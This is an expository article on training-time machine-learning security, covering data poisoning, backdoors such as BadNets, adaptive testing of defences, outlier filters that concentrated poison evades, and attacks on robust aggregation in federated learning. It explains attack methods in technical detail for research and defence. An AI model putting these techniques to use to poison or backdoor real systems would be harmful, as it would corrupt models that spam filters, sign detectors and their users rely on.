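# Developing and testing attacks and defences together in training-time machine learning security

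## Training-time attacks, defences and adaptive testing

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from examples. A spam filter learns from past mail, and an image classifier learns from labelled photographs. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples, so anyone who can influence the examples or the training process can influence the finished model. Training-time attacks do this, most commonly through data poisoning, which means changing or adding training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Test-time attacks leave the model unchanged and alter the inputs it receives once it is in use.

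Poisoning is hard to carry out because the attacker needs some control over the training process, but it has happened. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists several cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Other attackers submitted near-copies of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, so that its classifier would mislabel the whole family.

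Researchers have proposed many defences. Most are public, so attackers can read about them, and a defence that stops earlier attacks may do little against an attacker who has studied it. Testing a defence against such an attacker is harder for poisoning than for test-time attacks.

### What attackers want

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning by its aim. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. For example, a spam filter might block so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off. Targeted poisoning causes errors on one chosen input or a small set, such as photographs of a particular person. Backdoor poisoning plants behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a pattern, phrase or condition chosen by the attacker. Owners can usually detect indiscriminate poisoning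 because standard performance figures drop, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, but a good backdoor hardly changes those figures.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built what became the standard example of a backdoor. They started with a network that reads MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 99.5% accuracy. They copied a random share of the training images and brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, where the originals are always dark. They then gave the copies a false label and retrained the network on the enlarged set. They tested all 90 pairings of true digit and false label, such as a 1 labelled as a 5. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of images with the bright pixel.

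The same method worked on a detector of US traffic signs. When the trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, the detector classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing it as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained detector. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. But average accuracy hid a larger drop in one class. When the trigger was a small picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a buyer might have noticed by checking each class separately.

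Part of the backdoor also survived retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US network and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded the model might do. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network retrained from a clean US network scored 70.2% on signs with the trigger, so the backdoor accounts for roughly nine points of the loss. If the attacker amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger by a factor of twenty before release, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs.

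### What attackers control

All of these figures depend on a threat model, a statement of what attacker and defender each know, control and want. The BadNets attacker is the firm that does the training. A customer sends it a network design and training data, receives a trained network back, and accepts the network if its accuracy on held-out examples reaches an agreed level. The attacker may do anything except change the design or fail that check. Gu and colleagues used this freedom in some of the digit attacks, where they had to adjust the training settings before the network would learn the poisoned data at all. Someone who can only add images to a public dataset has no such control, so the BadNets results do not necessarily apply to that person.

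That weaker attacker is probably more common. In the normal case, according to *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), the attacker can add examples to a pool from which the defender later collects, but cannot alter the data the defender already holds. The poison takes effect when the defender next retrains.

The poison rate is the share of the training set that the attacker controls. The digit attack in BadNets still worked when marked images made up only 10% of the set. BadNets gave these images false labels, which a person looking through the data could spot. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the content of the examples, and each one keeps its correct label. Vassilev and colleagues give malware detection as a natural setting for this, since attackers can submit files to a shared platform but antivirus tools assign the labels. Clean-label attacks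 typically need more poisoned examples to succeed.

Researchers score the result with two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unattacked inputs. A defence needs a low ASR and high clean accuracy. A detector that answered "stop sign" to every picture would have an ASR of zero against the Post-it attack, but it would be useless because it would mislabel every other sign.

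Defences differ in when they act. A pre-training defence cleans the data before the model learns from it (the name is unrelated to the "pre-training" phase of language models). An in-training defence changes the training procedure so that a small number of bad examples has less influence. A post-training defence inspects or repairs the finished model, for instance by trying to reconstruct a hidden trigger or by removing suspicious neurons. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that nearly 60% of the defences act after training and 33% during it. Defences that act only on the data before training are rare. The stage determines what a defender must have. For example, a customer who receives a finished network from a malicious trainer, as in BadNets, can't use a pre-training defence because they don't have the poisoned data.

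### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is designed without regard to the defence under test. For example, running BadNets (2017) against a filter published years later is a static test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one "constructed after a defense has been completely specified". The attacker uses knowledge of the defence and can do anything the threat model allows.

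Athalye and colleagues studied defences against test-time attacks, in which small changes to an image make a classifier fail. They examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, all presented as resistant to an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel. The researchers designed attacks to get around this and broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

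Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. This is a step function, so no useful gradient passes through it. Its inventors designed an attack for such inputs, and their model, which was also trained on attacked images, kept 80% accuracy against it. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forwards as usual but replaced the step function with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to 30%, which is lower than the same kind of training achieves without the encoding. An attack designed for a particular defence can therefore still be weak, so calling a test "adaptive" does not establish how strong it is.

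A worst-case target makes the problem precise. Let $A$ be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, and let $\mathrm{ASR}(a,d)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $d$. The quantity that a defender wants to know is

$$R(d)=\max_{a\in A}\ \mathrm{ASR}(a,d).$$

No experimenter can run every attack in $A$. An experimenter runs a list $L$, perhaps five published attacks, and reports the highest success rate among them. Every attack on the list also belongs to $A$, so

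$$\max_{a\in L}\ \mathrm{ASR}(a,d)\ \le\ R(d).$$

The reported figure is a lower bound on the worst case. Adding an attack to the list can raise the figure but never lower it. A high figure is therefore strong evidence against a defence, whereas a low one may mean that the defence is good or that the list is poor. Athalye and colleagues similarly note that one successful bypass refutes a defence, but its defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Only a proof can bound $R(d)$ from above. Such a proof, or certificate, guarantees that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction.

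Static and adaptive tests of the same defence can give very different results. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a classifier on 50,000 images, of which an attacker has poisoned 500, a poison rate of 1%. Without a defence, the backdoor has an ASR of 99%. The company then installs a filter that discards training images with an unusual bright patch. In the static test, the attacker does not know about the filter and keeps using a bright patch, and the ASR falls to 3%. In the adaptive test, another attacker reads the filter's description, spreads a faint pattern over the whole image instead, and reaches an ASR of 85%. The filter lowers the ASR by 96 percentage points in the static test but by only 14 in the adaptive one, and the company knows only that $R(d)$ is at least 85%.

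Suppose the company changes the filter so that it catches faint patterns too, and the second attack drops to 5%. This is again a static result, because the attacker designed the pattern against the old filter. Athalye and colleagues ask for a new adaptive attack after every change, and compare the final one to evaluating a model on test data. Vassilev and colleagues likewise want the people who propose a defence to try to break it. They add that this takes time and effort, which is one reason new defences often look strong until somebody else attacks them.

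### What changes when the attack comes before training

Testing at training time costs far more. An attacker who alters a finished classifier's input can try a change, look at the output and try again, and Athalye and colleagues took between 100 and 10,000 such steps per attack. A poisoner's search has another search inside it. Cinà and colleagues write the general problem in two levels, here slightly simplified:

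$$\max_{\delta}\ L(V,\theta^{\star})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^{\star}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(D\cup D_p^{\delta},\theta).$$

On the right, the defender trains a model by finding the parameters $\theta^{\star}$ that best fit the clean data $D$ together with the poisoned examples $D_p^{\delta}$. On the left, the attacker chooses the changes $\delta$ to the poisoned examples to maximise the resulting model's error on a set of inputs $V$. The attacker has to train a new model to measure exactly how well each choice of $\delta$ works.

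Attackers can reduce this computation by training a surrogate model that needs less of it and hoping that the poison also works on the real model, or by using a simple patch that needs no optimisation. Experimenters face the same computational demands and are tempted to keep the list $L$ short, which loosens the lower bound. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing power in test-time work. By the same reasoning, an experimenter who stops after three poison designs has mainly shown what those designs can do.

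Results also vary between training runs. Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same poisoned data give different models, and the backdoor may work better in one than in the other. The ASR in the formulas above should therefore be an average over runs. If an experimenter tries many attacks once each and reports the highest ASR, that figure may come from a lucky run and could even exceed the true worst-case average. Differences in set-up add further variation. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found poisoning and backdoor attacks highly sensitive to the details of the test, and researchers had not been testing rival methods under the same conditions.

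Results from several attacks also need to be combined differently for training-time and test-time attacks. Athalye and colleagues advise testers to take the most successful attack for each image and then average over the images, since a test-time attacker can choose a different attack for each one. A poisoner has to choose one training set before the model exists. Suppose one backdoor fools the model on half of the images and another backdoor, in a separately trained model, fools it on the other half. The per-image method gives a success rate of 100%, although neither attack exceeded 50%. A fair evaluation of backdoors compares whole attacks, including attacks that mix several kinds of poison in one training set.

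### Who moves last

At test time, the defender releases a model and the attacker responds to it. Poisoning often reverses this order. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied people who alter their photographs before posting them, so that face-recognition systems trained on the pictures will fail. Once a company has copied a picture, its owner can no longer change that copy. The company "acts second", because it can still choose how to train its model and can even wait for better methods to appear.

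The side that moves last has an advantage. If the attacker moves last, the defender's best option is to choose the defence with the lowest worst-case attack success rate (ASR), which gives $\min_d\max_a \mathrm{ASR}(a,d)$. If the defender moves last and can see what the attacker did, the outcome is $\max_a\min_d \mathrm{ASR}(a,d)$, which is never higher. In a hypothetical case with two attacks and two defences, each defence stops a different attack entirely and lets the other succeed 90% of the time. The ASR is then 0% if the defender picks second and 90% if the defender picks first.

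A defender who moves last may still be unable to see the attack. A trainer with 50,000 scraped images does not know which 500 are poisoned, or how. Some experiments therefore use an oracle defender, who is told how the attack works and what it targets, to measure how much moving last helps under ideal conditions. The attacker can also plan ahead. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the attacker expects the trainer to use a particular hardened form of training and designs the poison to survive it. An attacker unsure of the trainer's choice could poison small portions of the data in different ways, one for each likely defence. The trainer can anticipate this in turn, and the paper acknowledges that this cycle has no natural end.

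In the definition of an adaptive attack, "after" refers more to what the attacker knows than to when the attacker acts. A trainer who runs a published defence unchanged has in effect moved first, even if the poisoned images arrived months before the training run, because the attacker could read the method while making them. $R(d)$ is then the right target. A trainer who can keep the method secret, or change it once the data is in, may do better than $R(d)$. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) takes the cautious approach of preparing the model for an attacker who knows the training procedure, on the view that anything hidden from a real attacker can only help the defence.

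Many systems keep learning after release, so an attacker can add poison later as well. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) lets the attacker choose how many poisoned examples to add and when, either at the start of training or at a later update. The attackers of Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal all made their poison after the first release and relied on updates to bring it into the model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that a face-recognition company can avoid new poison by training only on old pictures, since faces change slowly. The operator of a spam filter cannot do this, because spam changes and the filter has to learn from new mail, some of which spammers write.

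## Filtering outliers from spam and review data

Some of the earliest cases of data poisoning involved spam filters. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) warn that attackers will try to exploit a learning system's ability to adapt. Mason (2008), *interesting paper*, is a post to the mailing list of the open-source spam filter SpamBayes that shares the abstract of a paper by Blaine Nelson and colleagues. They attacked SpamBayes with spam containing huge dictionaries of ordinary words. After training on these messages, the filter treated ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate mail. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. They also built a "focused" attack, which uses knowledge of particular emails to stop the victim from receiving them.

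Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). It measures how much adding each message to the training set changes the filter's accuracy, and leaves out messages that lower it a lot. RONI stopped some of the attacks, but the defender has to retrain for every message and needs a sample of trusted mail to test the filter on. It may also miss a focused attack, which targets an email that has not arrived yet, because the trusted sample may contain nothing like that email.

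### How the filters work

Data sanitization takes less computation and removes outliers before training. It assumes that poisoned examples must look unusual to change the model much. The defender gives every training example an anomaly score, discards the highest-scoring examples in each class, and trains on the rest. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such filters. Its text experiments represent each email or review as a list of word counts, which is a point in a space with one dimension per word.

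- The centroid filter removes examples that are far from the average of their class.
- The slab filter also measures distance from the class average, but only along the line that joins the averages of the two classes. It ignores differences that have nothing to do with telling the classes apart.
- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and removes the examples that this model fits worst.
- The singular-value decomposition (SVD) filter finds a small set of directions that accounts for most of the variation in the data. It removes examples that lie far outside those directions.
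- The nearest-neighbour filter removes examples whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away.

All five filters compute their scores from the full training set, which includes the poison. An attacker can therefore influence the filter as well as the model.

### The attacker's problem

Let $D$ be the clean training data, $D_p$ the poison and $V$ a set of test examples. Let $F$ be the region of examples that the filter accepts. An attacker who knows the defence faces this problem:

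$$\max_{D_p}\ L(V,\hat\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}\big((D\cup D_p)\cap F,\ \theta\big),\quad |D_p|=\varepsilon|D|.$$

This is the two-level problem from the previous section, except that the defender filters the data before fitting the parameters $\hat\theta$. The accepted region $F$ depends on $D_p$. A budget of $\varepsilon=3\%$ means three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones.

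Koh and colleagues used a linear support vector machine (SVM) as the defender's model. It gives each word a weight and classifies an email by the sign of the weighted sum. Training minimises the hinge loss $\ell=\max(0,\,1-y\,\theta^{\top}x)$, where $x$ is the email and $y$ is its label, $+1$ or $-1$. The loss is zero when the model classifies an example correctly with a margin of at least 1, and it grows without limit as the model's error gets larger. Even with this simple model, nobody can solve the two-level problem exactly at a realistic size.

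### A bound on every attack

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, replaced this problem with an easier one whose answer is approximately an upper limit on the damage. They began with a fixed filter, one that the poison cannot influence, and made three changes:

1. They used the loss on the clean training data in place of the test loss. The two are close if the dataset is large enough and the training method keeps the weights small.
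2. They added the loss on the poison. Losses are never negative, so this can only raise the total.
3. They assumed that the defender keeps all the clean data, which is reasonable if the filter discards few clean examples that matter.

With these changes, the attacker and the defender are fighting over the same quantity, the total training loss. For a dataset of $n$ clean examples, the worst case then satisfies

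$$\max_{D_p\subseteq F}\ \min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\mathcal{L}(D\cup D_p,\theta)\ \le\ \min_{\theta}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\mathcal{L}(D,\theta)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\Big].$$

The bracket on the right is easy to compute because it involves only the worst example the filter would accept. Any choice of $\theta$ gives a valid upper limit. The algorithm of Steinhardt and colleagues finds the worst acceptable example for the current model, adjusts the model to fit it better, and repeats. The lowest value of the bracket found during this process is the bound, and the examples collected form an attack. If the loss is convex, and so has no false minima, the gap between the attack's training loss and the bound shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

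The bound covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which no list of tests can do, but its reliability depends on the approximations. Steinhardt and colleagues give the example of a threshold that removes 30% of the data, and with a filter that strict, the third change is a substantial assumption. Their method also needs the clean data, which a defender under attack does not have, so they present it as a way to assess defences at the design stage.

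They first gave the defender the true class averages and combined the centroid and slab filters. They called this defender an "oracle", although it knew nothing about the attack. They tested the filters on two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s (13,007 training images) and telling dogs from fish (1,800). Even with 30% poison, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, and the certified limits were 7% for digits and 10% for dogs and fish.

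Text was much easier to attack. On the IMDB dataset of 25,000 reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true averages. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the weakness to these irrelevant words, which add dimensions that enlarge the region the filter accepts without moving the two classes further apart.

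A real defender has to estimate the class averages from the poisoned data. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image tasks with up to 5% poison, but with 30% their attack raised the error from 1% to 40% on digits and from 1% to 22% on dogs and fish. The poison shifted the estimated averages, which rotated the line between them. The slab filter measures distance along that line, so it then accepted points far outside the original accepted region. The averages move in proportion to the amount of poison. In a simplified example where 1,000 clean points have an average of zero, adding 30 points at a distance of 10 moves the average by about 0.3, while adding 300 moves it by about 2.3.

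### Concentrated poison

Koh and colleagues kept the poison to 3% and looked for attacks that would pass all five filters. Their main idea was to concentrate the poison at very few points. The nearest-neighbour filter removes a single strange email because it has no close neighbours, but keeps fifty nearly identical ones because they are close to one another. Concentration also helps against the SVD filter, because a large cluster can create one of the main directions of variation in the data, and against the loss filter, because fitting fifty identical examples lowers the training loss more than fitting one.

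This restriction does not weaken the attacker against a two-class SVM. Koh and colleagues proved that if some set of poisoned examples leads the defender to certain parameters, then copies of just two distinct examples, one per class, lead to the same parameters. The proof requires a fixed accepted region that is convex for each class, so that the average of any accepted examples from one class is also accepted. Under the hinge loss, an example that is misclassified or inside the margin affects the parameters in proportion to $y\,x$. Sixty such examples with the same label therefore have the same total effect as sixty copies of their average, which the filter also accepts.

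A defender could respond by deleting duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy. In text, some noise is unavoidable because word counts must be whole numbers. If the optimization gives 0.3 occurrences of a word, the attacker uses one occurrence with probability 0.3 and none otherwise. This keeps the average count at 0.3 but raises the expected squared count from 0.09 to 0.3, which pushes examples outwards. Over thousands of words, the added distance can take an example past the centroid filter's threshold. Koh and colleagues therefore constrained the expected squared distance after rounding, and repeated each rounded example two or three times to keep the poison concentrated.

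The centroid and slab filters depend on averages that 3% poison can hardly move, so concentrating the poison is not enough to defeat them. But because the averages are so stable, the attacker can use the clean data alone to compute almost exactly where the filters' thresholds will lie, and then search only among examples inside them. Koh and colleagues also tried recomputing the thresholds as the poison changed, but on spam this raised the error by only a few percentage points.

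### Three ways to approximate the problem

The remaining difficulty is that each candidate poison requires a newly trained model. Koh and colleagues found three ways around this.

The influence attack starts with some poison and improves it in small steps. For a poisoned example $(\tilde x,\tilde y)$, it estimates the effect of a small change $d$ on the test loss as

$$\Delta L\approx-g^{\top}H^{-1}\big[p(\tilde x+d)-p(\tilde x)\big].$$

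Here $p(\tilde x)$ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the parameters, and the bracket measures how this gradient changes as the example moves. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss. Its inverse converts the change in gradient into a change in the trained parameters, which the vector $g$ converts into a change in test loss. After each step, the attack moves any example that has left the accepted region back to the nearest point inside it. The calculation with $H$ is slow when there are many words, and the search can get stuck at a poor solution.

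The KKT attack takes its name from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the solution of an optimization problem. It reverses the order of the search. The attacker first picks "decoy" parameters $\theta_d$ that misclassify many test examples, and then looks for poison that makes the defender learn them. To find plausible decoys, Koh and colleagues added test examples with flipped labels to the clean data and trained on the mixture. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the defender will learn $\theta_d$ if the pulls of all the examples cancel out there:

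$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_d;x,y)+\sum_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\in D_p}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_d;\tilde x,\tilde y)=0.$$

The sum over the clean data is now a constant. The attacker only has to choose two poisoned examples, and the number of copies of each, so that their combined contribution cancels this sum as nearly as possible. This requires no retraining, so the attacker can try many decoys and keep the best.

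The min-max attack builds on the 2017 algorithm, which replaces test loss with training loss and uses minimax duality, the exchange of the maximum and the minimum in the bound above. The original version repeatedly adds the acceptable example with the highest loss. At low poison rates the model may never fit such examples, and the loss filter then removes them. Koh and colleagues therefore accepted only examples with low loss under the decoy parameters. These examples push the model towards the decoy, and as it gets closer, their loss falls and the loss filter becomes less likely to remove them.

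### Results on spam and reviews

Each filter removed 5% of the training data from each class. Koh and colleagues ran the filters separately and scored each attack by its result against the filter that limited it most. With 3% poison, their attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The Enron figures for the three attacks were as follows.

| Attack | Error, test set known | Error, test set unknown | Computing time |
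|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | 286 minutes to reach 17% error |
| KKT | 22.6% | 16.5% | 27 seconds to reach 17% error |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 28 minutes for the first decoy, which gave 23.0% error |

IMDB was too large for the influence attack, so Koh and colleagues ran only the other two there.

The same filters had defeated every existing attack in their tests. These tests were static, because none of the attacks tried to evade the filters, and they made the filters look effective. An attack can also be adaptive against one filter and static against another. The 2017 algorithm was designed to pass the centroid and slab filters but not the loss filter, which limited the error it caused on Enron to 10.0% even after Koh and colleagues had improved the algorithm's handling of word counts. An earlier form of the influence attack also stayed within the centroid and slab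 thresholds but spread its poison out. The loss and SVD filters removed much of that poison, and the error stayed at or below 11%.

The damage on Enron was far out of proportion to the number of poisoned emails. If the defender could directly minimise the number of training errors, three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones could cause at most three extra errors per 100 clean ones. With any more than that, the original model would have fewer errors in total, so the defender would choose it instead. But SVMs minimise the hinge loss, which has no upper limit, so a few extreme examples can outweigh many ordinary ones. Koh and colleagues suggest a loss with an upper limit as a possible remedy. Such a loss is harder to minimise, and an attacker might exploit that by steering the training towards a bad solution.

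The new attacks did less damage on the two image tasks that Steinhardt and colleagues had certified than on text. On all ten handwritten digits, however, 3% poison still raised the error to 13.7% against the loss filter and 15.2% against the centroid filter. Whether filtering is enough therefore depends partly on the dataset.

### What the attacker had to know

The main results assume an attacker who sees the clean training data and the test set and knows the training procedure. Koh and colleagues justify this as a cautious assumption for a defender, but they also tested attackers who knew less. When the attacker had to use the clean training data in place of the test set, the min-max attack lost about five percentage points and the influence attack more than seven.

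They also varied the defender's regularization, the penalty that keeps the model's weights small, from a tenth of the value the attacker expected to ten times that value. With the weakest setting, the min-max attack still reached 22% error against the centroid filter, while the influence attack fell below 10%. A stronger penalty generally increased the error against the centroid filter, even though it limits the effect of any single example, because a more constrained model has trouble fitting the poison and the clean data together.

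The loss filter was the exception to this robustness, greatly reducing the damage from all three attacks when the defender trained with a single quick pass over the data or used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected. The attacker has to predict which examples the defender's model will fit well, and small changes in training can make that prediction wrong. A defender could gain some protection by keeping the training details secret, although an attacker could respond by leaving a larger safety margin. These experiments gave the attacker the clean training data, which an outsider trying to poison a private mail filter would not normally have.

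The attacks also evade only automatic filters. Koh and colleagues did not require the poisoned examples to have correct labels, so a person reading the suspicious emails might notice the poisoned ones. A person could check the 124 poisoned emails (3% of the Enron training set) by hand, but only if they were first separated from the other 4,137.

### From linear models to deep networks

Much of this theory does not apply to deep networks. Their training loss is not convex, so neither the bound of Steinhardt and colleagues nor the proof that two distinct examples are enough remains valid. Koh and colleagues leave open whether their attacks would work on deep networks, and note that poison that succeeds with one random starting point might fail with another.

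Later papers on deep networks often treat it as settled that attackers can evade outlier filters. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) cites earlier work to argue that attackers can easily bypass sanitization, and proposes using the same techniques in its own attack. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) cites Koh and colleagues, among others, to argue that filters fail because they assume poison lies far from clean data. Such citations provide little evidence about deep networks when the cited experiments used linear models.

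*Witches' Brew* (2020) tested an anomaly filter directly by poisoning 4% of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Averaged over six runs, the filter removed 248 poisoned and 252 clean images when set to discard 10% of the examples it checked. Random removal would have caught 200 poisoned images. At 20%, the filter caught 467, compared with 400 by chance. These figures imply that it checked 5,000 images, of which 2,000 were poisoned, so about three quarters of the poison remained even at the stricter setting. The filter may have failed partly because two fifths of the images it checked were poisoned, too many for them to be outliers. The result agrees with the work on spam, but it concerns one filter and a different kind of attack, so it doesn't show how much damage Koh's attacks would do to a deep network.

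Filters may also have more trouble with deep networks. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* points out that examples with similar inputs can pull a network's parameters in very different directions. A filter that measures distance between inputs can therefore miss the harmful examples. Defenders can instead measure distance between the features the network computes internally, and Cinà and colleagues report that this can detect targeted and backdoor poisoning. But the network learns those features from the poisoned data, so the attacker may be able to influence them, much as the 30% poison moved the class averages in the digit experiment.

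Cinà and colleagues also list the attacks that no sanitization method had mitigated by 2022. They include backdoors whose poison comes from solving the two-level problem, and clean-label attacks that solve the same problem to lower overall accuracy. They also include backdoors with "semantic" triggers. A semantic trigger is a meaningful part of the scene, such as a pair of glasses, so it need not look unusual in the training data.

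## Robust averaging in federated learning

The filters for spam and reviews need access to the training data, but in federated learning the server that builds the model never sees that data. Many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together without sharing their data. In each round, the server sends the current model to some or all of the clients. Each of these clients trains it a little further on its own data and returns an update, which lists the changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates, applies the result to the model and starts the next round. According to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), Google's Gboard keyboard uses federated learning to predict the next word, and Apple's Siri uses it for speech recognition.

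An attacker who controls a client can poison the model in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker adds bad examples to the client's dataset and lets its software compute the update as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the software and sends the server any update they choose. This allows updates that no dataset could produce, but the attacker has to break into the device.

Servers usually combine the updates by averaging them. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single hostile client can then dictate the result. If the $n-1$ other clients send $V_1,\dots,V_{n-1}$ and the attacker wants the average to be $U$, the hostile client sends

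$$V_n=nU-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}V_i.$$

For example, if nine clients send single numbers that add up to 9, a tenth client can force an average of −50 by sending −509. An attacker can do the same to any weighted sum that gives every client some weight. Forcing an exact result requires knowing the other updates, but an attacker who only wants to ruin the model can send any enormous number.

### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

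Blanchard and colleagues wanted a rule that tolerates up to $f$ hostile clients out of $n$. They first considered choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two hostile clients can defeat this rule together. One sends an extreme update that moves the centre of all the updates far away, and the other sends an update at the new centre, which the server then selects.

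Their solution, Krum, ignores distant updates. It gives each update $V_i$ the score

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert V_i-V_j\rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $V_i$. The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. A variant called Multi-Krum selects several updates in this way and averages them, which usually gives a more accurate model. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, nine years after the proof for Krum.

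Two other rules treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter across the clients. The trimmed mean removes the $\beta$ largest and $\beta$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, where $\beta$ should be at least the number of hostile clients.

Krum's guarantee is that its choice points, on average, in roughly the right direction. It requires $2f+2<n$ and

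$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma<\lVert g\rVert.$$

Here $g$ is the true gradient, $d$ is the number of parameters, and $\sigma$ measures how much honest updates vary per parameter. $\eta$ depends only on the numbers of honest and hostile clients, and equals 6 for ten clients of which two are hostile. The honest updates must therefore agree closely, and the condition gets harder to meet as the model grows. Clients can reduce $\sigma$ by computing each update from more examples. The proof also assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) points out that this is false in federated learning, where each person's phone holds different data.

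### Hiding inside the honest spread

An attacker can exploit disagreement among honest clients. In a hypothetical example, ten clients each send one number, their proposed change to a single parameter. If all are honest, they send −4, −2, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The average, the median, the trimmed mean with $\beta=2$ and Krum's choice with $f=2$ are all 1. The attacker then takes over two clients that would have sent 1 and 4.

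| Rule | All honest | Both hostile clients send −100 | Both hostile clients send −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | −19.5 | −0.1 |
| Median | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | −0.67 | −0.5 |
| Krum | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The three robust rules limit the damage from the crude attack, although the trimmed mean still becomes negative because it removes the two highest honest values along with the two hostile ones. In the second attack, each hostile number lies inside the honest range of −4 to 6, so no rule can detect it as an outlier, and all four now move the parameter in the wrong direction. Krum does worst, selecting the honest value −2, which has a low score because the two hostile values are right next to it. Krum's guarantee doesn't apply here because the honest numbers have a standard deviation of about 2.8, and six times that is far more than the true value of 1.

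*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) used this idea against full-sized models. The attacker estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each parameter from the updates that the hostile clients would have sent if they were honest. The hostile clients then all send $\mu+z\sigma$ for every parameter. To choose $z$, the attacker works out how many honest clients must have values further from the mean for the hostile value to become the median. With 24 hostile clients out of 50, two such honest clients are enough to make a majority. Two is 4% of 50, and about 4% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so $z$ can be as high as 1.75.

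Krum is especially vulnerable when there are many parameters. If $d$ parameters vary independently across honest updates, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared distance between two honest updates is about $2d\sigma^2$, because each differs from the mean in many parameters. A hostile update that shifts every parameter by $z$ standard deviations from the mean lies at a squared distance of about $(1+z^2)d\sigma^2$ from an honest one. With $z=1$ the two distances are equal, but the hostile updates are also identical to one another, which lowers their scores, so Krum tends to select one of them.

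In CIFAR-10 experiments where 20% of the clients were hostile and used $z=1$, accuracy dropped by 66% with Krum and 45% with the trimmed mean, but by only 28% with plain averaging. These must be relative losses, since the model reached only 59.6% without an attack. With Krum, accuracy dropped by 33% even when only 5% of the clients were hostile. Averaging did best because the honest majority diluted the small shift, but Baruch and colleagues note that the attacker could have one client send an enormous update in case the server uses averaging.

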